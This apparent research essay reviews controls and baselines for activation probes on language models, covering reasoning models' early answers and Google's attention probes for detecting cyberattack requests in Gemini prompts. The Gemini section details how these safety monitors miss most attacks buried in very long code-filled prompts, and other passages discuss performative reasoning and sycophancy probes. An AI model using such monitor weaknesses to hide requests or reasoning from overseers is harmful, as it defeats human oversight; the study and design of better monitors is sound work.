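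High selectivity on such a task would not prove that an attention probe only reads the property. A control task measures memorisation, which takes many weights, whereas multiplying relevance by polarity takes very few. If the activations are narrow, a single attention head has too few weights to learn thousands of random signs, so it could fail the control task and still compute the property by multiplication. High selectivity is therefore a weaker reason to trust a probe than low selectivity is to distrust it.

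### Labels that match on position

A probe may also score well by using an activation's position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted each into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether inserting it led to the right answer, then trained linear probes to predict the label. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than late ones, so a probe could estimate an activation's position and predict the label from the success rate at that position.

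One control gives every activation at a given position the same random label. This is a true control task because the same positions appear in training and test. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the labels and the particular questions.

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
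|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Position alone explains little of the real score. The first control also shows that a linear probe can memorise labels by position to some extent, which the second control can't show.

For a probe that reads the whole text, the equivalent shortcut is length. If a model writes more when it is about to be wrong, length predicts correctness. Even a mean-pooled probe, which has no attention, can measure length. If it scores the opening token 1 and every other token 0, it outputs 0.1 on a text of 10 tokens and 0.01 on one of 100. Shuffling the real labels among texts of similar length would show how much of an attention probe's score comes from length. Matching on position within the text would not, since the probe uses every position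 at once.

### Untrained models

Another control keeps the true labels and replaces the model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. This model has learned nothing about language, so anything the probe can still predict comes from the words, the architecture and the probe's own training.

Probes can score surprisingly well even on untrained models. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network over ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on its activations identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy, against 96.6 percent on ELMo's trained second layer. But the probe on the untrained network also did much better on random tags, so it was probably relying on word identity. Its selectivity, meaning its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones, was 20.6, against 31.4 for the second layer. The accuracy gap was wider for grammatical links,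 at 79.9 percent for the untrained network and 84.5 percent for the second layer. A probe with enough training data can make up for what the model never learned, and Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 result by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained models clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had less data.

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* applies the control to probes that are more like attention probes. Its small language models were trained on short stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote, each with a specified topic, theme, style and narrative feature. The probes pooled all of a story's activations with learned weights and predicted these labels. In the best-performing pooling rule, each token's weight is a weighted sum of its activation's entries, without a softmax. Like an attention head, this probe can multiply two features of the same token.

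With the attention layers of the 35-million-parameter model disabled, the probes kept 50 to 80 percent of their relative accuracy. When all the model's weights were random, they kept about 40 percent, which was still above chance. The paper doesn't specify which pooling rule produced these figures, but its conclusion that training makes the activations more useful for these labels is sound. The results also show that the probes could get much of their score without the model moving information between positions. A story about pirates probably contains the word "pirate", so a probe that can pool over every token only has to learn which words go with which topic.

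The paper also compares its probes with GPT-4o-mini, which read 200 stories and identified the topic in 49 percent of them and the theme in 22.5 percent. The probes clearly beat it on all but the smallest story model. But the probes had trained on about 250,000 labelled stories, while GPT-4o-mini had only a list of possible answers, so their higher scores are not good evidence that a model with a few million parameters understands themes better than GPT-4o-mini does.

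A model with random weights is an imperfect stand-in for "no computation". Its layers still mix words together at random, and some of those mixtures may make a property easier to extract. A trained model's embeddings also place similar words near each other, which lets a probe handle words that weren't in its training data. A probe on the trained model might outperform one on the random model for this reason alone. Disabling attention in a trained model gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, so a lower probe score may reflect this mismatch.

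### Baselines that see only the text

The most direct test is to measure how well a classifier does without the model. For probes that read one word or phrase, Tenney and colleagues gave the same classifier word embeddings that ignore context. They also tried a convolutional baseline, which combines each word's embedding with those of its neighbours. If a probe on the activations beats the classifier on embeddings, the context helped. If it also beats the convolutional baseline, the activations must supply something that a learned combination of nearby words doesn't.

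The convolutional baseline is especially useful because Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a word's activation often reveals the words beside it. An attention probe on bare embeddings processes each word separately, so it can't tell "not good" from "good" with an unrelated "not" elsewhere in the text, except through a position bias. An attention probe on the activations can, even if the model has only stored each word's neighbours. A convolution before the attention probe gives the text-only baseline information about neighbouring words too.

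Text-only baselines sometimes outperform probes on activations. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a model that picks one path through a small symbolic environment also represents the path it did not pick. On 293 matched pairs of environments, a probe on the activations, with its design fixed in advance, had a paired accuracy of 2.0 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that received the text and the model's choice. A later experiment revealed a flaw in the design, since a decoder that could identify the chosen path could sometimes work out the other by elimination. Sion argues that the definition of what an experiment is looking for should include such baselines. This matters more when a probe reads every token, because the probe then has access to all the candidates and can do the elimination itself.

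Work on benchmark contamination, which tests whether a model saw certain texts in training, has a similar problem. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews an earlier probe that separated seen from unseen texts with an AUROC of 0.698. The two groups came from different periods, so they differed in topic and style, and classifiers with no access to the model also do well on that benchmark. The probe scored 0.540 and 0.519 on models deliberately trained on part of a dataset, where both groups came from the same source.

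Braun also found that a single baseline figure can mislead. In six tests on real models, the accuracy that surface differences between the texts could explain varied from layer to layer, by up to 29.1 points in one test. A researcher who subtracts the score at the embeddings from the score at layer 20 may therefore credit the model with knowledge when the later layer only makes the same surface clue easier to detect.

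The text-only baseline should be the same attention probe, with the same number of heads and training examples, trained on the model's embeddings. This shows how well the probe can do when the model has only looked up the words. A strong enough text classifier can learn anything that the text determines, so a probe on the model's activations could do worse than one and still be reading the property from them.

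### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline score can also understate what a model's activations contain. Suppose 90 percent of words have a fixed tag, the other 10 percent could take either of two equally common tags, and the embeddings identify only the word. The baseline scores 95 percent, since it guesses right on half of the ambiguous words. Now suppose an activation holds the correct tag for the ambiguous words and nothing about the rest. A probe on it scores 55 percent, getting all of the ambiguous words and half of the rest right. Subtracting the baseline gives −40 points, even though the activation holds exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

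Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes, as in their measurements on ELMo. With B for the embedding and φ for the activation, the conditional score is

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and 0 is a vector of zeros. In the example, the first probe gets 100 percent and the second 95, so the activation earns 5 points.

In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, conditional scores showed that only the part-of-speech information already available from the embedding faded in the later layers, while the part that depends on context lasted much deeper. Subtracting baseline scores had made it look as if part-of-speech information in general faded. Conditioning made no difference for names and sentiment. All the probes were linear, and those for sentiment used mean pooling.

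The method can be applied to attention probes. One probe would receive each token's embedding joined to its activation, and another would receive the embedding joined to zeros. The second probe can already pick out words and add up their scores, so the difference in performance would exclude anything a probe can do with the embeddings alone. This may be the best suited to attention probes of the controls here.

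Comparing a probe given both embeddings and activations with one given only embeddings can still credit the model with too much. In the polarity example, suppose the embedding shows which token is relevant, and only the activation shows whether that token's polarity is positive. A probe given only the embeddings performs at chance. Given both, a single attention head can multiply relevance by polarity and classify every text correctly. The comparison attributes the whole gain to the activations, although the probe did the multiplication.

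### Tracking a login session

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, combined several of these controls. The model read about 4,000 invented sessions on a login page. Three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. A session can be in one of six states, and the text never names the current one. A linear probe predicted the state from one activation after each event.

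| Method | All cases | Cases where order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an activation | 88.6% | 80.8% |
| Transcript alone | 76.9% | 53% |
| Best possible without the order of events | – | 60.4% |
| Always guessing the commonest state | 20% | – |

The last column gives the most convincing comparison. "Login, logout" and "logout, login" contain the same events but end in different states. On such cases, no method that knows only which events occurred, and how often, can score above 60.4 percent. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this limit applies to methods of any capacity. A linear probe reading one activation exceeded the limit by 20 points, so the model must have carried information about order into that activation.

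The experiment also tested an untrained model, which scored much lower, and meaningless labels that depended only on the transcript's wording. Because the wording came from recurring templates, a probe could learn these labels, and in the early layers it did. The fourth layer had the best score on the real labels, but the rest of the analysis used layer 18, where memorised templates were less of a concern.

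An attention probe with a position bias would weaken the main argument, because it could find the last login or logout in a session and identify which it was, even from bare embeddings. Beating the order-blind ceiling would then show only that the probe had access to the order of events.

Counting is a starker example, because an attention probe could do the counting itself. The linear probe often confused two failed attempts with a locked account. When five to eight uneventful turns had passed since the last failure, it correctly identified "two failures" only 10 percent of the time. The experimenter concluded that the model doesn't store the count, which is a somewhat stronger claim than linear probes at one position can support. In a session without a logout, suppose an attention probe gives a weight of 1 before normalization to the opening token and to one token in each failure message,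 and almost none to the rest. If failures have a value of 1 and the opening token 0, the output for k failures is k/(k + 1). That is 0.67 for two failures and 0.75 for three, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. Someone who saw only this probe's score would conclude that Qwen stores the count. Running the same probe on the embeddings would reveal the mistake, because it would do just as well there.

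The experimenter also checked the errors. If the model held a wrong count, two probes trained on separate halves of the data should both find it. On the cases that the original probe got wrong, the two agreed only 34 percent of the time, which suggests that these probes were guessing. High agreement would not have proved that the model held a wrong count, because two attention probes could have learned the same shortcut from texts in both halves.

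### What each control leaves open

| Control | What it can show | What it leaves open for an attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels that recur | How much the probe can memorise from these activations | Whether it does a simple computation that needs few weights |
| Shuffled labels | The floor, and any leak between training and test | The probe's capacity |
| Labels matched on position or length | How much of the score comes from that shortcut | Every other shortcut |
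| Untrained model | What the probe achieves without anything the model learned | Whether a gain comes from better word embeddings or from the property itself |
| Same probe on word embeddings | What the probe can compute from separate words | Whether the activations add the property or only neighbouring words and word order |
| Conditional probing | What the activations add to the words | Which of the two, model or probe, combined the added part with the rest |
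| Order-blind ceiling | That the probe's input contains information about order | Whether the model used the order or the probe did |

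## Predicting a reasoning model's answer before it is written

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes to predict the answer at every point in that working, and concluded that the probes read the answer from the activations and compute nothing extra. Some of their evidence is good, but the control they base this conclusion on is the weakest part.

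### The experiment

They studied two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). Each model answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge exam, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The MMLU questions mostly test recall, while the GPQA questions take several steps of reasoning.

The probes had the one-head design of Kantamneni and colleagues, with a separate probe for each layer. The label was the letter the model chose, whether or not it was correct. In training, each probe received responses cut off at random points, so its input did not always include the conclusion. In testing, it gave a probability for each of the four letters after every token.

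Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer early. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short, inserted the start of the final answer, and recorded which letter the model then ranked highest. They also had a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and name the letter the model seemed likely to give. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

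On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor early on. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe was over 90 percent confident in option B before R1 had written any of this reasoning. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the text and the activations don't match, without implying deception.

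On GPQA, all three methods started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the reasoning went on, where zero means they gained at the same rate. For R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

The case for reading starts from three scores on R1's MMLU responses.

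| Probe | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 32 | 87.98% |
| Linear probe | 32 | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 25 | 28.24% |

These figures average over every position in a response, so late positions, where the text often reveals the answer, count as much as early ones. The attention probe must still have done well early on, because even if it were always right in the second half of each response, it would need 76 percent accuracy in the first half to average 88.

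The probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues concluded that their probes are "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation".

### What the two baselines can show

A probe trained on random letters, like one trained on shuffled labels, scores at chance on new questions whatever its capacity, which is about 28 percent here. A control whose labels recur across questions would be more informative. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects, so researchers could assign each subject a random letter and measure how well the probe learns the assignment.

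The linear probe's task was harder because it had to read the answer along one direction at every position. Its failure is good evidence that R1 does not represent its answer that way, but a linear probe trained at one well-chosen position, such as the end of the question, might still succeed.

The linear probe may also have been badly tuned. Boppana and colleagues tried nine training settings for the attention probe, whose accuracy ranged from 25 to 88 percent across them. They then trained the linear probe with the setting that worked best for the attention probe, which may not suit a linear probe. I doubt that tuning would close a gap of 56 points, but 31.85 percent is a lower limit on the accuracy a linear probe can reach here.

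The attention probe's high score and the linear probe's low score could also arise if the attention probe computes the choice itself. While reading the question, R1 might represent how well each option fits without yet comparing the options. The activation at the end of option B would then hold two features, "this is option B" and "fits well". An attention head whose query responds to fit, and whose value vectors read the letter, would pick out the best option. With fit scores of 1, 5, 2 and 1 for the four options, the softmax gives option B 92 percent of the weight. The attention probe would then be confident in B even though the model had not compared the options, while a linear probe applied to one token at a time would do badly.

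### Evidence from the layers

The comparison between layers is better evidence than either baseline. Each layer had its own probe, trained on the same responses and labels. In R1, the probes failed up to about layer 20 and succeeded from there to layer 60. The activations at every layer reflect the whole text so far, so a probe that could work out the answer from the words alone should also have succeeded at layer 5. It is also hard to see how a single attention head could encode the meaning of "New World Order". The model's first 20 layers must therefore have computed something the probes needed.

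In GPT-OSS, however, probes on the first few layers also had some success, so some of its answers may be predictable from fairly shallow features of the text. A probe can also fail because its training went wrong. Among the smaller models in the study, probes failed at most layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions but succeeded at others, and Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training in the 14-billion one. Unstable training is a less likely explanation for R1, where the failures were grouped in one block of layers and the successes in another.

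Comparing layers doesn't help test whether the model rates the options and the probe picks the highest-rated one, because the ratings might also first appear around layer 20.

### Evidence from forced answering

Forced answering shows that the model itself can often give its final answer early, so the probe did not find something the model had no access to. But the text inserted to force an answer passes through every layer, and those layers can compare the options as they process it. The result therefore shows that the model could have answered at that point, but not that its activations already held the choice.

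At the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU, forced answering was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. This is expected if the probe recovers part of the information the model can use. In the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the probe was much more accurate than forced answering throughout. Boppana and colleagues suggest that small models perform poorly when their reasoning is cut off. If so, forced answering cannot confirm the probe's predictions for that model.

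Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied a similar method after every sentence of a model's reasoning. In the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. When they changed a fifth of the numbers in the text up to that sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. So the answer is often settled well before the model stops writing.

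They found the timing depended more on the model than on task difficulty. Google's Gemma 4 typically settled after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and the GPT-OSS model after 43 to 68 percent. This only partly conflicts with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA, because Scalena and colleagues discarded questions the model could answer correctly with no reasoning, which are the ones where one would expect the most performative reasoning.

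### Smaller models and harder questions

DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. The probe's accuracy rose with the size of the model, whereas a probe that solved the questions by itself should do about equally well on any model's activations.

| Model | Accuracy of the best attention probe on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.38% |
| 7 billion | 64.46% |
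| 14 billion | 71.81% |
| 32 billion | 73.41% |
| 671 billion (R1) | 87.98% |

Boppana and colleagues attribute this to a small model knowing fewer answers and having to reason its way to them, which leaves less for a probe to find early on. Consistent with this, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. But a probe that computes the answer by combining the model's features would show the same trend, because a smaller model supplies poorer features. The small models' probes also had different training settings from R1's and fewer weights, because the small models' activations are narrower. The trend is evidence against a probe that works from the words alone, but it is compatible with one that finishes a computation the model has begun.

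The probes also transferred to harder questions. R1's MMLU probes scored 67.77 percent on GPQA without further training and 67.78 percent after training on 19 GPQA questions. GPT-OSS's probes scored 50.74 percent. A probe that had only learned which words go with which answers in MMLU would not transfer like this. However, these scores again average over the whole response, and on GPQA the probe started low and improved along with the monitor, which had access only to the text. Much of R1's 68 percent could come from late in the reasoning, where the probe might be detecting the model's written conclusion.

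Boppana and colleagues also compared the probe's confidence with how often the model changed course, using phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", which the probe had not been trained to predict. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, R1's probe began at 90 percent confidence or more and never dropped below it. Those responses contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The probe's confidence therefore tracks something about how the model reasons, though the reason may only be that easy questions produce both confident probes and little hesitation. Shifts in the probe's prediction did not reliably coincide with individual changes of course, and the relationship varied with the model, the dataset and the window size.

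### Two missing baselines

Two further comparisons would help to interpret the 88 percent. One is the same attention probe on R1's word embeddings. It might predict the answer from the words alone, because test writers leave clues, such as a correct option that is longer than the others, and a reasoning text may signal its conclusion long before stating it. The failures in R1's early layers suggest that this probe would score low, but the results from GPT-OSS's early layers suggest that it would not always be at chance.

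*Why2Speak* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether a model will decide to intervene. Before the model had reasoned, the probes were only modestly better than a word-frequency classifier given the prompt, but afterward they were much better. A text-only baseline therefore matters most when a probe is highly accurate before reasoning starts.

The other comparison is to give a different model R1's question and reasoning, and use a probe on that model to predict R1's answer. Two capable models will choose the same option on most recall questions, so this probe might predict R1's choice without access to R1's activations. In that case, a high score for the probe on R1 would be poor evidence that R1 in particular had settled on the answer, because many models know it.

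In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried this on a related task. They trained linear probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Overall, the other model's activations worked about as well. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions, so whether one model was right was a good guide to whether the other was. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

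For R1, too, the most informative questions would be those on which the two models choose different letters. A probe that predicts R1's letter from R1's activations but not from the other model's would show that the information is specific to R1. This result still would not show whether R1 or the probe made the final comparison between the options.

### Linear probes before the reasoning starts

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a much simpler probe. The paper gave five small chat models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read only the activation at the final colon. Its direction was the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes", minus the average for those it answered "no". Such a probe cannot multiply features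 or select which tokens to read.

The probe predicted the model's eventual answer well on three of the four tasks. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

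On the tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, the answer was almost fully readable before the reasoning began. It was much less readable on logical deduction, where the models often needed to reason. Boppana and colleagues found the same pattern between MMLU and GPQA, but this result does not depend on a probe that could have computed the answer itself.

The probe also predicted the models' mistakes. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was right about anachronisms only 67 percent of the time, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that detected real anachronisms would have scored far lower. A text-only classifier might still learn the model's habits, for example if the model objected to any sentence that mentioned a phone. Cox and colleagues did not test such a classifier.

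They think the probe finds concepts such as "implausible", which settle the answer in context, and do not claim that the model has a feature meaning "my answer is A". This explanation suits yes-or-no questions, because a single concept decides them. A four-option question requires a comparison, so a model could have rated every option without any one activation encoding which was rated highest. The natural way to test this in R1 would be a linear probe trained only at the end of the question, which Boppana and colleagues did not report.

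Cox and colleagues also tried their method on a reasoning model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, where the AUROC was above 0.9 for anachronisms but considerably lower than in the chat models on everything else. They suspect that reasoning models work out most answers in the text they write. But such models do make some decisions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning.

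### The final answer or the next option mentioned

A model comparing options names them repeatedly, and its activations must carry each name just before it appears. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe could detect the upcoming name and seem to have found a decision. They tested this on synthetic puzzles with several named candidates, using a small probe on one activation at a time. They looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6 percent of the time. A second probe, trained to find the final answer, was correct 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent by chance.

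Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce the early prediction of answers on MMLU-Redux with the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their attention probe scored 29.4 percent, hardly better than the 26.7 percent from always guessing the most common letter. It reached 91.5 percent only at the end. However, their probe used only the latest 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues' probe on the same model used everything so far and averaged 64 percent. The difference may arise because the useful activations are in the question, among the answer options. This would fit a model that rates the options as it reads them, but Han and colleagues did not test where the information was.

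An attention probe over the whole text so far gave a different result. The test used positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU questions where the next letter the model would mention differed from its final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, and the probe for the next letter beat its own by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe was 40 points above the baseline, so it was not just copying a letter from the text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent.

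This supports the main finding of Boppana and colleagues on a different model, and makes it very unlikely that the probe solves the questions itself. Han and colleagues still don't call it evidence of when the model decided. If the model rated the options wrongly, the probe would arrive at the same wrong letter as the model, whether the model had already chosen that letter or the probe's softmax chose it first.

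## Comparisons of attention probes with simpler probes

An attention probe beat a linear probe by 56 points on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but gaps that large are unusual. When researchers compare pooling methods on text and train each one well, the methods mostly differ by a few points, and the best method varies by dataset. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026), a study of classifying users' intentions in conversations, describes systematic comparisons as sparse and domain-specific.

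### Text: the best simple rule depends on the dataset

EleutherAI compared attention probes with mean-pooled and last-token probes on activations from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Eleven of the datasets came from an earlier project, MOSAIC, and covered tasks such as news topics, jailbreak prompts and product reviews. The others came from a 2023 study, Neurons in a Haystack. Mean-pooled probes generally did better than last-token probes on the MOSAIC datasets and worse on the Haystack ones.

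An attention probe can imitate either mean pooling or a last-token probe, so it should do well on both MOSAIC and the Haystack datasets. On MOSAIC, probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, but probes with one head had mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the Haystack datasets, one head was enough to beat mean pooling, but even eight heads were not clearly better than a last-token probe. A last-token probe is an attention probe with an extreme position bias, but with limited data, training may produce a different solution that fits the training texts and not new ones. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simple rule suits the dataset.

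Matching the better rule is useful in itself when we don't know in advance which rule is better. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their evaluation to measure this kind of benefit. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and reported its test score. By this measure, a new method helps if adding it to the options raises the test score, even if other methods beat it on most datasets.

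McKenzie and colleagues found a small advantage for attention when they trained six kinds of probe on synthetic messages to judge the stakes of a conversation and tested them on outside data. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and probes on the last token did consistently poorly. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires every token. Max pooling came close to the best probes only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax pooling scored slightly higher on the test data. With few training examples, mean pooling did best.

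*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that the ranking of probes on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed with the test data. Attention probes scored slightly higher than mean-pooled probes on new synthetic messages about high-stakes situations (0.996 against 0.993), but lower on real conversations (0.755 against 0.774), where last-token probes scored about 0.69. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, last-token probes scored highest and mean-pooled probes lowest. The replies shared a template and usually differed only in their final words, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes that difference. Attention probes scored almost as high as last-token probes on held-out sycophancy examples (0.974 against 0.976).

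### When learned weights do worse

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that attention pooling consistently performed worse than mean pooling. Their probes predicted whether a safety classifier would label a model's reply unsafe. To make a probe portable between models, they replaced each activation with its angles to 600 reference examples.

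On one of the two datasets, five of the six models gave unsafe replies to only 2.0 to 6.6 percent of prompts, so each had roughly 12 to 40 unsafe examples among 600 for training. From those few examples, an attention probe must learn both which tokens to read and what to look for in them. Giving the rare class more weight in training helped the attention probes substantially but did not help the mean-pooled probes overall. The attention probes still did worse than the mean-pooled ones, and on that dataset the gap was widest for long replies. On ordinary activations, attention pooling came close to mean pooling, so the failure is specific to combining attention with angle features.

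An attention probe can also rank examples well but give poor probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out right. Attention probes separated right from wrong forecasts about as well as covariance probes, but were persistently overconfident. The researchers favoured a mean-pooled probe for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an AUROC of 0.768 and an average gap of 0.054 between predicted and actual accuracy, but an attention probe for the larger GLM-4.5-Air, with an AUROC of 0.783 and a gap of 0.102.

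*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained probes to identify the important steps in a model's reasoning. Transformer probes with one or two layers that used the full set of activations did worse than simpler probes on averaged activations, and took much more compute to train.

Some of the advantage attention probes show over simpler probes is partly due to the simpler probes being badly trained. EleutherAI's mean-pooled probes improved when they were trained with LBFGS, which suits small convex problems, instead of AdamW, the optimiser used for the attention probes. Eight-head attention probes always beat the AdamW version but only mostly beat the LBFGS one. Kramár and colleagues saw a larger effect on 12 public datasets, where the median AUROC was 0.975 for their attention probe and 0.814 for a linear probe trained with the same settings.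 A linear probe from earlier work, trained with ordinary logistic regression, reached 0.944, so most of the apparent advantage came from training the linear probe with settings tuned for much larger probes. The linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 also used the attention probe's settings.

### Vision: where the model leaves its information

Attention probes have outperformed linear probes by much larger margins on image models, and the margin depends on how the model was trained. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares the two on ImageNet, where the task is to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The linear probes read the summary token or, if the model had none, the average of all patches. The attention probes used 32 queries.

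| Frozen model | Linear probe | Attention probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL, trained to generate images | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |
| MAE, small, trained to fill in hidden patches | 47.4% | 64.6% | 17.2 |
| MAE, large | 76.0% | 79.3% | 3.3 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.1 |
| DINOv2, large, trained partly on whole-image features | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.4 |

Training a model to match images with captions pushes it to collect the content of the image in one place, which leaves little for an attention probe to gather. Training it to fill in patches creates little such pressure. The choice of probe can even reverse a comparison between models. The medium-sized MAE scores 6.6 points below a model called BYOL under linear probing but 0.5 points above it under attention probing.

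For that MAE, the paper also reports that averaging all patches gave 66.7 percent, and weighting the average with a single learned query gave 71.7. Using twelve queries and a learned projection of the patches raised this to 75.1. Weighting the patches therefore accounted for 5.0 points of the gain, and the larger probe for another 3.4.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) also found mean pooling less accurate than attention, in probes for combinations of colour and shape in three models. *WildFin* (2026), which classifies fish behaviour in video, found the same for nearly every model it tested, but mean pooling did substantially better on V-JEPA-2-L. The paper suggests that this model's training spreads information over many tokens, and that attention overemphasised a few of them. The attention probe could also have weighted all tokens equally, so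 its training must have led it to a worse solution.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used short prompts for training because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the chips' memory. They tested the probes on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of computer code, with an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

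The attention probe missed 88 percent of the long attacks, although it missed only 10 percent of the short ones. Its softmax shares out a fixed total of weight among all tokens. Suppose ten attack tokens each have a query score 8 higher than the code tokens, so that each counts 2,981 times as much as a code token. Let the value score be 5 for the attack tokens and −1 for the code. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack receives 97 percent of the weight and the output is 4.8. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it receives 3 percent and the output is −0.8, so the probe calls the prompt harmless. (The text of the paper describes the problem as too many false alarms on long prompts, but its results show missed attacks and no false alarms at all.)

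MultiMax, the hard-maximum version, takes the highest value score from each head, regardless of how much code surrounds the token that produced it. But a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance of triggering a false alarm.

The windowed version computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and outputs the highest average. Within a window, each token shares weight with only nine others, so distant code cannot dilute the signal from an attack. A stray token with a high value score triggers the probe only if its query score also gives it most of the weight in its window.

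| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean-pooled | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with softmax, used with hard maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Trained and used with hard maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
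| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Switching to a hard maximum only after training caused false alarms, as expected. During softmax training, a token with almost no weight can have a high value score without penalty, and the hard maximum then selects such tokens. Training on long prompts fixed the ordinary attention probe but raised the cost of training 22-fold. An automated search, which used a language model to rewrite the probe's code about 2,500 times, also found designs similar to MultiMax.

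Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed probe for their further experiments. Its overall error was 2.6 percent, against 3.5 percent for plain attention, on a measure that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. The difference is modest even though plain attention failed almost completely on long attacks. On the public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, plain attention did slightly better than the hard maximum, scoring 0.975 against 0.969.

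### What a performance gap shows

Every probe received the same Gemini activations for the long prompts, but changing the pooling cut the share of missed attacks from 88 to 3 percent. Someone who had tested only the plain attention probe might have concluded that Gemini fails to represent attacks in long prompts. A better probe can thus correct an underestimate of what the activations contain, and in that case its advantage is not evidence against the model having computed the property.

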